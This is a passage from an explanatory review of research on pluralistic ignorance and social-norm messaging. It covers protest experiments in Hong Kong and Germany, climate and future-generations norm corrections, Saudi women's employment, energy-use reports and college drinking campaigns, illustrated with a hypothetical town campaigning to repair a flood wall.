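Next, people shift their attitudes towards what they have just done and towards the visible average. They shift their beliefs about others towards that average and towards their own attitudes (social projection). The benefit of the new norm also influences both.

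The simulations start with no misperception, because everyone's belief about others matches their own attitude. The new norm's benefit then begins to change attitudes. Others cannot see a change of attitude until the person behaves differently, and the first few people to behave differently hardly affect the average. Even people who have changed do not assume at first that others have too. Beliefs about others therefore fall behind attitudes, and pluralistic ignorance appears even if nobody is silent or dishonest. It peaks and then shrinks as more people switch. After 25,000 rounds it is gone, though it survives in parts of the network in extra simulations where people see only their own contacts.

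If real opinion behaves like this, some perception gaps would close without a campaign, though perhaps slowly, and norm information would only speed this up. Gavrilets and colleagues estimate that 500 rounds might take 50 to 100 days for a habit like recycling, which people can practice several times a day, and 10 to 40 years for a topic they encounter weekly or monthly.

They also compare tight cultures, which have strict norms and punish people who break them, with loose cultures, which are more permissive. They assume that people in tight cultures give more weight to what others seem to want, give less weight to their own attitudes, and treat visible behaviour as a poorer guide to what people think. In the simulations, the peak of misperception was higher but briefer in loose societies than in tight ones.

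Tight societies changed slowly, but when the new norm had a benefit, more of their members eventually adopted it. In loose societies, people who were deeply attached to the old norm ignored both the benefit and their neighbours. Gavrilets and colleagues therefore suggest that campaigners in loose cultures advertise the benefits of change and publish accurate polls. In tight cultures, they suggest that campaigners make it safer to speak, for instance through anonymity or legal protection.

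This advice comes entirely from simulations. Gavrilets and colleagues chose how tightness affects each weight, so the contrast between cultures partly reflects their assumptions. The timing of the peak also makes the model hard to refute. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues found more pluralistic ignorance about climate change in looser countries. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest this is because the survey took place when pluralistic ignorance in those countries was near its peak. If the survey had found more of it in tighter countries, the model would have explained that too, because tight cultures adjust slowly. They recommend surveying the same places repeatedly, which would properly test the model.

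The larger problem for anyone who hopes to prompt collective action is that the payoff leaves out free riding. The benefit b stays the same however many people act, and a belief that others support the new norm can only push a person towards it, never lead them to decide that they aren't needed. The game that produces thresholds also leaves out free riding, because each extra neighbour who switches raises the payoff from switching. Aghbolagh and colleagues added changing opinions to that game and roughly reproduced the Princeton findings on student drinking. Students drink together partly for company, so a model without free riding suits them better than people who are asked to pay for a wall.

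### Two experiments on protest

Protest is a good test of whether people join others or rely on them to act, because both are plausible. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment around the pro-democracy march that took place in Hong Kong every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study planned to, with a small bonus for accurate guesses. The correct answer was 17%, including students who were unsure but thought they were more likely to go than not.

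The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure. They then asked all the students again how many of the others would actually march. Two weeks later, they asked the students whether they had marched. In total, 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

| First guess about others' plans | Effect of the true figure on expected turnout | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
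|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 points | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 17% | Down 9.5 points | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Marching was a strategic substitute, meaning that students were less likely to march when they expected more others to do so. Those who learned that more students planned to march than they had thought were less likely to march, and those who learned that fewer planned to were more likely to.

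The percentages are based on very few marchers, only 37 of the 1,234 students. Among students who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who learned the true figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not learn it. If three more of those 113 had marched, the effect would have fallen from 6.4 points to 3.7. The effect on students who had guessed too low is statistically weaker still. But Cantoni and colleagues reassigned the students to imaginary groups 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would give such results, and this check agreed closely with their standard tests. The results are also supported by the fact that students who had guessed too high and those who had guessed too low moved in opposite directions, as substitution implies.

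Dishonest answers are an unlikely explanation. A student who wanted to please the researchers would probably have claimed to march after hearing that marching was popular, but the opposite happened. To check whether students hid sensitive opinions, the researchers also gave some of them a way to answer without revealing their individual views. The students had been open about their dislike of the Chinese Communist Party and their support for independence, but not about their support for violence.

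Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, used a similar design for a cause closer to the flood wall. On 20 September 2019, the youth climate movement Fridays for Future held rallies around the world and, for the first time, explicitly invited adults. Two weeks earlier, the researchers began surveying adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne. About 7% planned to go and another 28% leaned towards going. Shortly before the rallies, the researchers told two-thirds of the participants the combined figure for their city, which was between 32.5% and 36.7%. In December, 11% of the 1,510 people who completed every survey said they had taken part in their local rally.

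In Germany, people became 0.67 percentage points less likely to take part for each point by which they raised their estimate of others' turnout. In Hong Kong, the figure was 0.55. By the German estimate, a person who came to expect ten points more turnout would become almost 7 points less likely to go, a large drop when only 11% went. The calculation assumes that the message affected people only by changing how many participants they expected. If it also made the cause seem more popular, or less in need of help, the estimate includes those effects too.

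Without the experiment, the German data would have suggested the opposite. People who expected a high turnout were slightly more likely to take part, perhaps because people who plan to go assume others will too. A survey that finds more activism among people who think others are active is therefore poor evidence that raising people's estimates would make them more active.

In both experiments, learning the true figure changed individual estimates much more than it changed the average estimate. The Hong Kong students had guessed 15.8% on average, very close to the true figure of 17%, and the Germans had guessed 33%. The message raised some estimates and lowered others, so its effects largely cancelled out. In Hong Kong, 3.1% of the students who learned the true figure marched, compared with 2.7% of those who did not. Where most people guess too low, as they do about concern over climate change,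 a true figure would mostly raise estimates. In these two protests, higher estimates made people less likely to take part.

The participants also learned about other people's plans, which greatly overstated turnout. In Hong Kong, 17% planned to march and 3% did. In Germany, about 35% were planning to go or leaning towards it, and 11% went. A campaigner who publicises intentions may therefore discourage people from joining by leading them to expect a much larger crowd than the one that comes.

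### Why the protesters stayed away

Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations and call their evidence for all three suggestive. One is that a march needs a certain number of people to show that the movement is alive, so each person matters less once enough others are going. In line with this, more altruistic students were more likely to march, even among students with similar political views.

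But a careful calculation of whether one is needed does not explain the numbers well. Students who had guessed too low and then learned the true figure expected about 13,000 more marchers across Hong Kong than the roughly 128,000 expected by similar students who did not learn it. One person makes no real difference to a crowd of either size. The students may still have felt less needed, but the researchers did not ask them whether they thought their own presence would matter.

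Another explanation is fear of the police. Students thought that a bigger march was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to bring a violent crackdown. If the added risk of a crackdown outweighs the added chance of success, expecting a larger crowd makes marching less attractive.

The third explanation is that people march for the sake of their reputation, since going to a small march shows more commitment than going to a big one. Students who marched after learning that fewer others would march had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views than other marchers' friends, and such friends are presumably the most impressed by that commitment. This explanation is the most convincing of the three for a crowd of this size because it does not require anyone to believe that they can change the outcome.

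Other research suggests that decisions to protest are complements, meaning that people are more likely to join when they expect others to. According to Cantoni and colleagues, earlier studies found that protest turnout rose with the spread of an online social network in Russia and of mobile phones in Africa, and that Chilean students were more likely to protest if their peers did. People can also learn through social networks, phones and peers when and where to meet and what the government has done, so none of these studies isolates the effect of expecting a bigger crowd.

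The effect of others' participation may also depend on who they are. A student who goes to a protest with classmates has company, which a student doesn't get from reading that 17% of survey participants plan to go. Cantoni and colleagues assume that their students already knew whether their close friends would march, so the message would not have changed their beliefs about those friends. Friends' participation could easily be a complement, making a student more likely to go, while strangers' participation is a substitute, making the student less likely to go.

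The political setting probably also matters. Cantoni and colleagues expect substitutes in long-running movements, where a supporter can skip one march without causing the movement to fail, and under governments that tolerate small protests but may attack large ones. They expect complements in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or be crushed. Where every protest is illegal, the police will come whatever the size of the protest, and a larger crowd makes each person safer.

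By this reasoning, a campaign for the flood wall looks more like the cases where people rely on others to act. The police won't attack anyone for signing a petition, so more signatures add little safety, and the campaign can survive without any particular resident. But the town is much smaller than Hong Kong, so each signature counts for more, and neighbours will notice whose name is missing. A pledge that takes effect only if enough others join could reassure residents who fear acting alone, though it would not stop others from waiting for someone else to sign.

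Participants in the two protest experiments were not told how many others were worried. That figure can make the danger seem more real and speaking up more acceptable, without suggesting that enough people are already protesting. This may be a reason to publicise concern instead of planned turnout, but campaigners still have to decide whether to mention how few people have acted so far. If they say "Most of your neighbours are worried, but only ten have signed", a resident who relies on others to act learns that she is needed, but a conditional cooperator learns that hardly anyone else is doing their share.

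## Experiments that told people how many others are concerned

In several experiments, researchers have told people how many others worry about a problem or want something done about it, which is the same kind of information as in the flood wall town's leaflet.

A resident who reads that seven in ten of her neighbours are worried might respond in any of four ways, and researchers have measured all four:

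- She raises her guess of how many neighbours are worried (a corrected estimate).
- She says that the town should repair the wall (a stated attitude).
- She says that she would sign a petition (stated willingness).
- She signs it (observed action).

To compare effects on such different outcomes, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. They usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.8 large.

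### Donations to a climate charity

For *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults in March 2021 whether they tried to fight global warming and whether people in the United States should. Sixty-two percent said they did, and 79% said people should. A month later, the researchers asked another 6,000 adults to guess these two figures. The average guesses were 10 and 17 percentage points too low.

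The researchers then split the 6,000 at random into three groups. One group learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, another learned that 79% think people should, and the control group learned neither. Next, each participant divided $450 between themselves and atmosfair, a charity that offsets carbon emissions. The researchers carried out the decisions of only 25 participants, drawn at random, but nobody knew in advance who they would be.

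People who learned the 62% figure gave $12 more than the control group, and people who learned the 79% figure gave $16 more. These are increases of 4.7% and 6.3%, or about 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations. At offset prices at the time, the extra money would cancel roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide, while a typical American causes about 16 tons a year.

To see whether the messages had also changed people's beliefs about others, the researchers asked how many Americans did or approved of six specific things, such as eating less meat and avoiding flights. They did not repeat the original questions, to avoid revealing the study's purpose. Estimates were 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations higher in the informed groups.

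Support for policies such as a carbon tax rose by 0.09 standard deviations among people who learned the 62% figure and by 0.07 among those who learned the 79% figure. But neither message clearly raised people's willingness to volunteer, attend a protest or contact an official. Andre and colleagues suggest that activism is harder to influence because it demands more of people, and they note that people may feel less needed when they learn that others already agree with them. This is the study's most discouraging result for anyone hoping to organise collective action, because signing a petition or going to a meeting is more like activism than like dividing up money from a researcher.

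### The people who responded most

The leaflet in the flood wall town is meant for people who are already worried, but in the donation experiment, people who weren't worried responded more than those who were. The 62% figure raised donations by $24 among people who said they were not worried about global warming and by $39 among people who did not believe that humans cause it. It had no clear effect on people who were worried or who believed that humans cause global warming.

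This was not because believers had no more to give, since about three-quarters of those in the control group could have given at least another $25. Andre and colleagues suggest instead that sceptics were surprised to find themselves in the minority. They also found that sceptics care more about loyalty to their own community and less about people in general, which might make them more sensitive to what their fellow citizens do.

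Hearing the 62% figure therefore seems to have led sceptics to give more, rather than leading a worried majority to act on concern they had kept hidden. A campaigner might be happy with either result, but only the second would show that pluralistic ignorance had been holding worried people back. The 79% figure had more even effects across the two groups, so it may have encouraged some worried people too. The researchers had also not committed in advance to comparing sceptics with believers, and findings from such exploratory comparisons more often turn out to be due to chance.

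Other results also suggest that the messages did more than correct people's estimates. People who had guessed too low gave $15 or $19 more than similar people in the control group, depending on the message. But people who had guessed correctly or too high did not give less when they learned the true figure. If anything, they gave slightly more, and the difference in effect between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

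The increases were also larger than the first survey would predict. In that survey, people whose guess was 10 points higher gave about $5.50 more when guessing the share who try to fight global warming, and about $6.50 more when guessing the share who think people should. At those rates, fully closing the gaps of 10 and 17 points would have raised donations by $5.50 and $11, but the actual increases were $12 and $16. Guesses are a rough measure of what people believe, so the survey may have understated how much those beliefs affect donations. Or the messages may have made global warming seem more important just before people decided how much to give.

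### Support for protecting future generations

Some of the researchers who asked Americans how many generations ahead people should plan have also tried to correct misjudgements of how much other Americans support protecting people who are not yet born. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, by Law, Gittle and colleagues, reports eight studies with 6,464 participants in total. Only the last study, with 796 participants, told people what others thought.

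Earlier studies showed that people underestimated public support. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, weighted to match the population, about 70% or more supported each of 20 proposals, which ranged from reports by Congress on the long-term effects of its laws to a retirement age of 75 for federal judges. A second sample of 1,000 guessed how many Americans supported each proposal, and their average guesses were 28 to 46 percentage points too low.

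For the experiment, Law and colleagues chose the ten proposals whose public support people had misjudged most. Participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, first guessed how many Americans supported each one. A random half then saw bar graphs of the true figures. Finally, everyone guessed again and rated their own support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly support).

| Outcome | Not shown the true figures | Shown the true figures | Effect in standard deviations |
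|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of others' support | 50.3% | 76.3% | 1.37 |
| Average support of their own, from 1 to 6 | 4.71 | 5.03 | 0.37 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the bar graphs gave a higher estimate than 91% of those who did not, and was more supportive than 64% of them.

A campaign on another subject would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers deliberately chose the proposals where the error was largest. Few people have a settled opinion on proposals such as a semi-autonomous think tank for future generations, so they may rely mostly on knowing that three-quarters of the country approves. The proposals also mentioned no costs. A score of 4 meant "somewhat support", so the average participant who had not seen the graphs was already in favour. The graphs may have strengthened supporters' views without persuading many opponents, and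 the researchers did not test whether anyone acted on their support.

The researchers tested the bar graphs only on Prolific, and another of their experiments gives a reason to be careful with results from there. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and considered whether it would matter if a child cut herself on it next week rather than a century from now. Then they read and wrote about what people owe to future generations. On Prolific, the exercise raised support for a different set of ten proposals by 0.21 standard deviations. In a nationally representative sample, the effect was only 0.06 and could have been due to chance, although it was clearer once the researchers adjusted for age, politics and other differences.

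### Eleven countries and a very small effect

*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested a similar correction with 3,653 participants in 11 countries and found that it changed very little. Participants first guessed how many people in their country believed that humans were mainly or partly responsible for climate change. They were all then reminded of their guess, and a random half also saw the true figure, which ranged from 71% in Indonesia to 88% in Brazil.

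Geiger, Köhler and colleagues looked at the effect on the roughly 3,360 people who themselves believed in human-caused climate change. These are the people pluralistic ignorance should be holding back.

| Outcome among believers | Effect of the true figure |
|---|---|
| Willingness to give their opinion on climate change to strangers | Up by 0.05 standard deviations (90% interval: −0.02 to 0.11) |
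| Willingness to change their own lifestyle | None found |
| Priority they want the government to give climate change | None found |
| Belief that people in their country can jointly prevent the harm | None found |
| Estimated share of others willing to change their lifestyle | Up by 1.5 points, possibly chance |
| Estimated share of others who want government action to be a high priority | Up by 1.4 points, possibly chance |

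Even the first effect is uncertain, since its interval includes zero. It is also small. If 140 of the 700 worried residents in the flood wall town were willing to speak at a public meeting, an increase of 0.05 standard deviations would bring the number to about 150. Ten more speakers could still matter at a meeting where no one has spoken up. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues make a similar argument based on the spiral of silence, but they measured only whether people said they were willing to talk.

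The researchers describe the evidence against any effect on lifestyle and government action as "extremely strong", with odds of more than 200 to 1 in favour of no effect. Those odds are exaggerated. They depend on which effect sizes are assumed to be plausible, and the calculation treated even effects of ten standard deviations or more as quite plausible. Under that assumption, a small effect counts as evidence for no effect. If telling people the true figure had raised their willingness to change their lifestyle by 0.08, the same calculation would still have favoured no effect by more than 40 to 1.

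The ranges of plausible effects are a better guide, and for both outcomes they run from about −0.1 to 0.08. This rules out an effect on attitudes as large as the one Law and colleagues found. It narrowly fails to rule out an effect of 0.07, which is how much the 79% figure raised support for climate policy in the American experiment.

The results may have been weak because participants did not believe the true figure. The researchers tested this with another 219 people in Brazil, where the misjudgement was largest. Those who did not see the figure gave an average estimate of 64%, against a true 88%. Those who saw it gave estimates 10.8 points higher. In Brazil, at least, the message closed a little under half the gap, but the effect faded afterwards.

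The content of the message probably explains more. People learned that most of their compatriots accept that humans cause climate change, but this hardly changed their view of what those compatriots would do or wanted the government to do, as the last two rows of the table show. Similarly, a resident of the flood wall town could accept that most neighbours believe the engineer about the cracks and still think that nobody else wants to pay for repairs.

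### A tournament in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 methods proposed by experts for encouraging climate action, in a single experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations* instead.

In one condition, the researchers tried to correct pluralistic ignorance. Participants guessed how many people in their country would agree that climate change is a global emergency, and then saw the result of a survey of 1.2 million people. Americans, for example, learned that 65% of Americans agreed. Participants in countries without a national figure saw the figure for their region of the world.

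The researchers then measured four outcomes:

- belief that climate change is real and serious, from 0 to 100
- support for nine climate policies, from 0 to 100
- willingness to share a fact about meat and emissions on social media
- effort on a dull task, in which participants searched pages of 60 numbers and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page finished, up to eight

In their discussion, Vlasceanu and colleagues single out correcting pluralistic ignorance as the most extreme failure among the 11 methods. It had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share. With about 5,000 people in each condition, an effect on policy support like the one in the American donation experiment should have been detectable.

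The result for tree planting is less clear. No method increased it in the main analysis. According to the discussion section, the correction reduced it, but the results section does not list the correction among the methods that did. Participants who had spent longer on a message tended to spend less time on the trees, perhaps because they had set aside a limited amount of time for the survey. When the researchers adjusted for this, the correction was one of five methods that increased the number of trees. That adjustment was exploratory, so the finding is more a reason to test the message again than evidence that it works.

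Two more of the methods also mentioned other people. One described how more and more people were becoming concerned and changing their habits, and it too increased tree planting after the same adjustment for time. The other was a flier that invited people to join their fellow citizens in cutting emissions, followed by 15 questions about it. It appeared to reduce tree planting, and among people who hardly believed in climate change it reduced willingness to share the fact about meat by up to 12%. Telling people who reject a cause that "we" are all working on it may annoy them.

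The tournament did not include a message about what share of people already act on climate change or think that others should, because Vlasceanu and colleagues did not want to deceive anyone and true figures for so many countries did not exist. According to Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, many earlier experiments used invented figures, which were often more optimistic than the truth. Such experiments can show how people respond when told that agreement is overwhelming, but a truthful campaign would usually have to report lower figures.

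### Why the climate results differ

Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence on correcting such misjudgements mixed, and the results of the three climate experiments are mixed too, though they conflict less than they seem to. In the American experiment, the 62% figure had no clear effect on people who already believed in human-caused climate change. In the 11-country study, the researchers analysed only such people, because there were too few sceptics. If sceptics are the ones who respond, the 11-country study could hardly have found much effect.

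The messages also differed. The American participants learned how many others try to do something about global warming, or think people should. Participants in the other two experiments learned how many others accept that humans cause it or call it an emergency. Conditional cooperators have more reason to respond to information about what others do than about what others believe.

The effect may also depend on how far people's guesses were from the true figure. An American who has just guessed 60% learns little from being told 65%. The tournament researchers do not report this gap, so the correction may have failed in some countries because participants' guesses were already close.

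The United States may be an unusually favourable place to test such messages. Vlasceanu and colleagues report that the best methods in the tournament had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and similar countries than in the world as a whole. Most theories of persuasion come from research in those countries. But the finding about the best methods does not show that correcting pluralistic ignorance worked better there.

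### Wives' jobs and vaccines

The best evidence that a correction can change what people do over several months comes from research on women's employment rather than climate change. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically had the final say on whether their wives worked. The great majority privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed.

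The researchers told a random half of the men how many others in their session agreed. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 23% of the men who were not told chose the service, compared with 32% of those who were.

Several months later, the researchers phoned the men. Among those who had not learned the figure, 6% said their wife had since applied for a job outside the home, and 1% said she had been to an interview. Among those who had learned it, the figures were 16% and 6%. The difference in how many wives had such a job was small and could have been due to chance. The husbands reported these outcomes themselves, but specific events are harder to exaggerate than attitudes.

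This case fits pluralistic ignorance almost perfectly. The men already held the opinion and presumably feared other men's disapproval, which the message addressed. No man could leave the job to others, because his own household earns nothing when his neighbour's wife goes out to work. Each man could also act immediately and alone, through a service the researchers offered him. A resident who wants the flood wall repaired, by contrast, benefits whether or not she helps, has no such service to use, and needs hundreds of other people to act too.

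Vaccination is closer to the flood wall, because other people's vaccination partly protects those who stay unvaccinated. *Providing normative information increases intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine* (Moehring et al., 2023) describes an experiment within a survey of more than 480,000 people in 23 countries. The researchers told some participants how many people in their country said they would accept a vaccine. This partly corrected participants' tendency to underestimate that number and increased their own intention to get vaccinated. The effect was similar across countries and came mostly from people who had been unsure.

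So the chance to rely on others did not cancel out the message's benefits. However, a vaccine also protects the person who takes it, and other people's acceptance is a sign that it is safe. The same experiment found mixed evidence that the message affected plans to wear a mask, and no clear effect on plans to keep a distance from others. It measured intentions, not actual vaccinations.

### Other explanations for the favourable results

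Participants may have answered to please the researchers. Someone who has just read that 79% of Americans think people should fight global warming can guess which answer the researchers hope for. To reduce this risk, Andre and colleagues offered everyone a $1 bonus for accurately guessing the figure beforehand, so that the true figure looked like feedback on whether they had won. They also kept the survey anonymous and made the main outcome a decision about real money. Law and colleagues asked people how much they supported the ten proposals soon after showing them bar graphs of how popular those proposals were, so the study's purpose was easier to guess.

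The weak results elsewhere make it less likely that people gave the answer a message seemed to call for just to please the researchers. Participants in the 11 countries and in the tournament had much the same opportunity to do this, but the messages had little effect on them.

A more serious problem is that participants in all the climate experiments, and in the one on future generations, answered in the same sitting as they saw the message. The typical American in the donation experiment took 18 minutes to complete the whole survey, and the typical participant in the 11 countries took just over six. Andre and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a single short message may wear off, and recommend campaigns that repeat it. A resident of the flood wall town might read the leaflet in March and not see a petition until May. Of the experiments discussed here, only the Saudi one shows that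 a correction can matter after such a gap.

The weak results may instead understate what a correction can do, because most participants already agreed. In the tournament, average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100, and half of all participants finished every page of the tree-planting task, so they could not have done more. But average policy support was 72, which left room for improvement, and writing a letter to a child who would read it in 2055 raised it by 2.6 points. Gloomy facts about climate change made people 12% more willing to share information. High starting levels may have hidden some of the correction's effect, but they cannot explain why it did worse than other methods that started from the same levels.

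### Where the effect fades

The next table shows the four outcomes separately. It leaves out two methods from the tournament that described what others were doing without giving a number.

| Study | Corrected estimate | Stated attitude | Stated willingness | Observed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre and colleagues, United States | Up by 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations, on related questions | Policy support up by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations | No clear effect on activism | Donations up by $12 to $16 |
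| Law and colleagues, United States | Up by 26 points | Support up by 0.37 standard deviations | Not measured | Not measured |
| Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 11 countries | Up by 10.8 points, tested only in Brazil | No effect found on wish for government action | Speaking up: 0.05 standard deviations; lifestyle: no effect found | Not measured |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues, 63 countries | Not reported | No effect on belief or policy support | No effect on sharing information | No increase in tree planting unless adjusted for time |
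| Moehring and colleagues, 23 countries | Partly corrected | Not the main outcome | Vaccination intentions up | Not measured |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, Saudi Arabia | Men learned the true figure | Most already agreed | Not the main outcome | Sign-ups up from 23% to 32%; more job applications and interviews later |

Wherever researchers checked, people revised their estimates of how many others are concerned. Norm information is meant to change these estimates and, through them, make people more willing to act. The effect weakens most at the second step. In the two American experiments, people's own positions moved only about a quarter to a third as far as their estimates of others, measured in standard deviations. In the 11 countries, they moved even less.

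The last link, from willingness to action, is harder to judge because few researchers have tested it. In experiments by Tiede and colleagues, the message raised stated willingness to donate but had no obvious effect on donations. The American donations and the Saudi sign-ups show that a correction can sometimes lead to action. But in both cases, researchers asked for one easy decision right after people learned the true figure, and nobody had to persuade a neighbour or organise a meeting.

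## What happened when people were shown the average behaviour of others

Norm feedback tells people how their own behaviour compares with that of others, whereas a resident who reads that seven in ten of her neighbours are worried about the flood wall has to make the comparison herself. For example, an electricity company may tell a household that it used more power last month than similar homes nearby. Such programmes have run for years, and meters record what people did, so they provide much better evidence about action than the experiments on opinion do. But the results are harder to apply to a public risk, partly because some people in any group already do better than the average.

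### Pull and surprise

Suppose the town's residents rate their concern about the wall from 0 to 10, and the average is 6. One resident is at 9 and another at 3. Each receives a leaflet with their own score and the average, and each moves a fifth of the way to the average:

new score = old score + 0.2 × (average − old score)

The resident at 9 drops to 8.4 and the one at 3 rises to 3.6, so their average stays at 6. The average for the whole town would also stay the same, because distances above and below an average always cancel out. The drop from 9 to 8.4 is a boomerang effect, in which someone who was already doing better than average moves towards the average.

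The average can stay the same while fewer people act. If only people at 8.5 or above would speak at a council meeting, the leaflet has left the town with one fewer speaker.

A message that works through surprise follows a different rule:

new score = old score + 0.2 × (true average − the person's guess)

The change now depends on how far people misjudged others, not on their own score. Suppose the resident who scored 9 had guessed that the average was 5, and the resident who scored 3 had guessed 3.

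| | Resident at 9 | Resident at 3 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leaflet | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Pull towards the average only | 8.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Surprise only | 9.2 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Both | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.4 |

A leaflet can easily teach a resident that her neighbours care more than she thought and still leave her less concerned, as happens to the resident in the last row who started at 9. A leaflet that gives a share instead of an average should mostly avoid this problem. If it says that seven in ten people are worried, a very worried resident is in the majority and sees no lower score to move towards.

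### Smiling faces in California

*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known demonstration of the boomerang effect, a study of 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read each household's electricity meter and left two messages on its door, a week apart. Each message gave the household's daily use, the neighbourhood average and energy-saving tips. For a random half of the households, the researchers also showed approval or disapproval by drawing a smiling face if the household had used less than average and a frowning face if it had used more.

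The table shows the change in the week after the first message, in kilowatt-hours (kWh) per day. The average household used about 15.

| Households | Average only | Average and face |
|---|---|---|
| Above average at the start | Down 1.22 | Down 1.72 |
| Below average at the start | Up 0.89 | Up 0.24, possibly chance |

More households were below the average than above it, because a few heavy users pulled the average up. After allowing for this, the message without a face saved only about 0.05 kWh per household per day, or less than half a percent. Households below the average had increased their use, and this boomerang effect cancelled nearly all the savings. The message with a face saved about 0.6 kWh, or 4%.

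Every household received a message, so these changes are measured against each household's own earlier use. A family that used very little electricity in the first two weeks, perhaps because it was on holiday, would probably have used more afterwards anyway. Heavy users would have tended to use less, too. Some of the boomerang effect and some of the savings may therefore be a return to normal use.

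Comparing messages with and without the smiling face is fairer, because households returning to their normal consumption should be equally common in both groups. Among low users, consumption rose by 0.65 kWh more without the face than with it in the first week, and by 0.88 kWh more over the following three weeks. Schultz and colleagues' test results imply standard errors of about 0.45 and 0.43. The first difference could easily be due to chance, and the second only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that the smiling face restrained consumption is therefore fairly weak, although the idea behind it is plausible.

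### Letters to millions of homes

The American company Opower applied this idea on a large scale with home energy reports, which compared each household with 100 neighbours in similar houses and gave energy-saving tips. In *Social norms and energy conservation*, Allcott (2011) analysed trials with 600,000 households, some of which received no reports. On average, the reports cut electricity use by 2.0%, about as much as a short-term price rise of 11% to 20% would.

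The heaviest-using tenth of households cut their use by 6.3% and the lightest-using tenth by 0.3%, so there was no boomerang on average. The signs of approval in the reports might have prevented one. But when Allcott compared households just on either side of the line between approval categories, the category made no significant difference to whether light users increased their consumption. The tips and regular reminders may also have helped everyone save a little, which could have hidden a small boomerang among light users. Because the 2.0% is the effect of the whole letter, these trials can't show how much of it is due to the comparison.

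Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 households at three sites for four to five years. Most households that got reports received them monthly or quarterly. After about two years, the company stopped sending reports to a random group of these households and continued with the rest.

At first, people cut their use within days of receiving a report, saved the most after about ten days, and then began to use more again. Among households with quarterly reports, the extra saving from an early report would have disappeared in just over three months without another. After the first four reports, these short-term responses were about a fifth as large, but the overall saving kept growing and was about 3% by the second year.

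Although a single letter produced only a short burst of effort, the saving after two years of reports shrank by only 10% to 20% a year once the reports stopped. Allcott and Rogers think the two years had given people time to form habits, such as turning off lights, or to replace bulbs and appliances. Even so, the effect in later years was 50% to 60% stronger among households that still received reports.

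The savings were much smaller in Germany than in the United States. Andor, Gerster and colleagues (2018), in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation Beyond the US*, ran a trial with 11,630 households in and around the city of Kassel, half of which received four letters over a year. The letters reduced electricity use by 0.7% (95% interval 0.2% to 1.2%), or about 16 kWh a year, compared with 191 kWh for quarterly reports in the United States.

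The Kassel households had less to cut. They used about 2,300 kWh a year, while an average American household used about 12,000, including more than 2,000 for air conditioning, which is rare in German homes. In line with this, the tenth of Kassel households that used the most electricity saved 3.1%. The letters also differed. German companies read meters only once a year, so the first three letters repeated the same comparison, which may have weakened them. But the letters also included a 10% savings goal and discounts on efficient appliances, which should have helped.

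At these rates, Andor and colleagues calculate that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide through letters cost about $505 in Germany, compared with $25 to $105 in the American trials. They considered a climate policy worthwhile if it cost no more than $38 per ton. The same letter can therefore be cost-effective in one country but not in another, even if people in both respond to their neighbours' behaviour in much the same way.

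### Posters about drinking

Colleges tried to reduce heavy drinking by telling students how much their peers drank, encouraged by findings like Prentice and Miller's that students misjudge one another. According to Schultz and colleagues, nearly half of 746 American colleges surveyed in 2002 had run these social norms campaigns. A typical poster said that most students have five or fewer drinks when they party. It did not mention the reader's own drinking, but all students, including those who did not drink, could compare themselves with that figure. Schultz and colleagues also cite estimates that between a fifth and nearly half of students underestimate how much others drink, so an accurate poster gives these students a reason to drink more.

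An early national evaluation, *Perception and Reality* (Wechsler, Nelson and colleagues, 2003), used student surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001 to compare 37 colleges that had social norms campaigns with 61 that did not. None of its seven measures of drinking fell at the colleges with campaigns, and two rose. The colleges had chosen whether to run a campaign, and those with more drinking were more likely to do so, so other differences between the colleges may have affected the trends. Michael Haines, who directed a national centre for such campaigns, blamed poor execution and said that many colleges had merely put up some posters.

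DeJong, Schneider and colleagues (2006) ran a better test in *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns*, randomly assigning 18 colleges to run a campaign or not. Three years later, students at the campaign colleges gave lower estimates of how much others drank, and reported drinking less themselves, than students at the other colleges. More intensive campaigns were associated with larger effects, which supports Haines's complaint. But the change in students' estimates accounted for only 16% to 40% of the effect on reported drinking, depending on the measure. The true share may be higher, because surveys measure such estimates imprecisely, or the campaigns may have worked partly by making drinking a topic of conversation.

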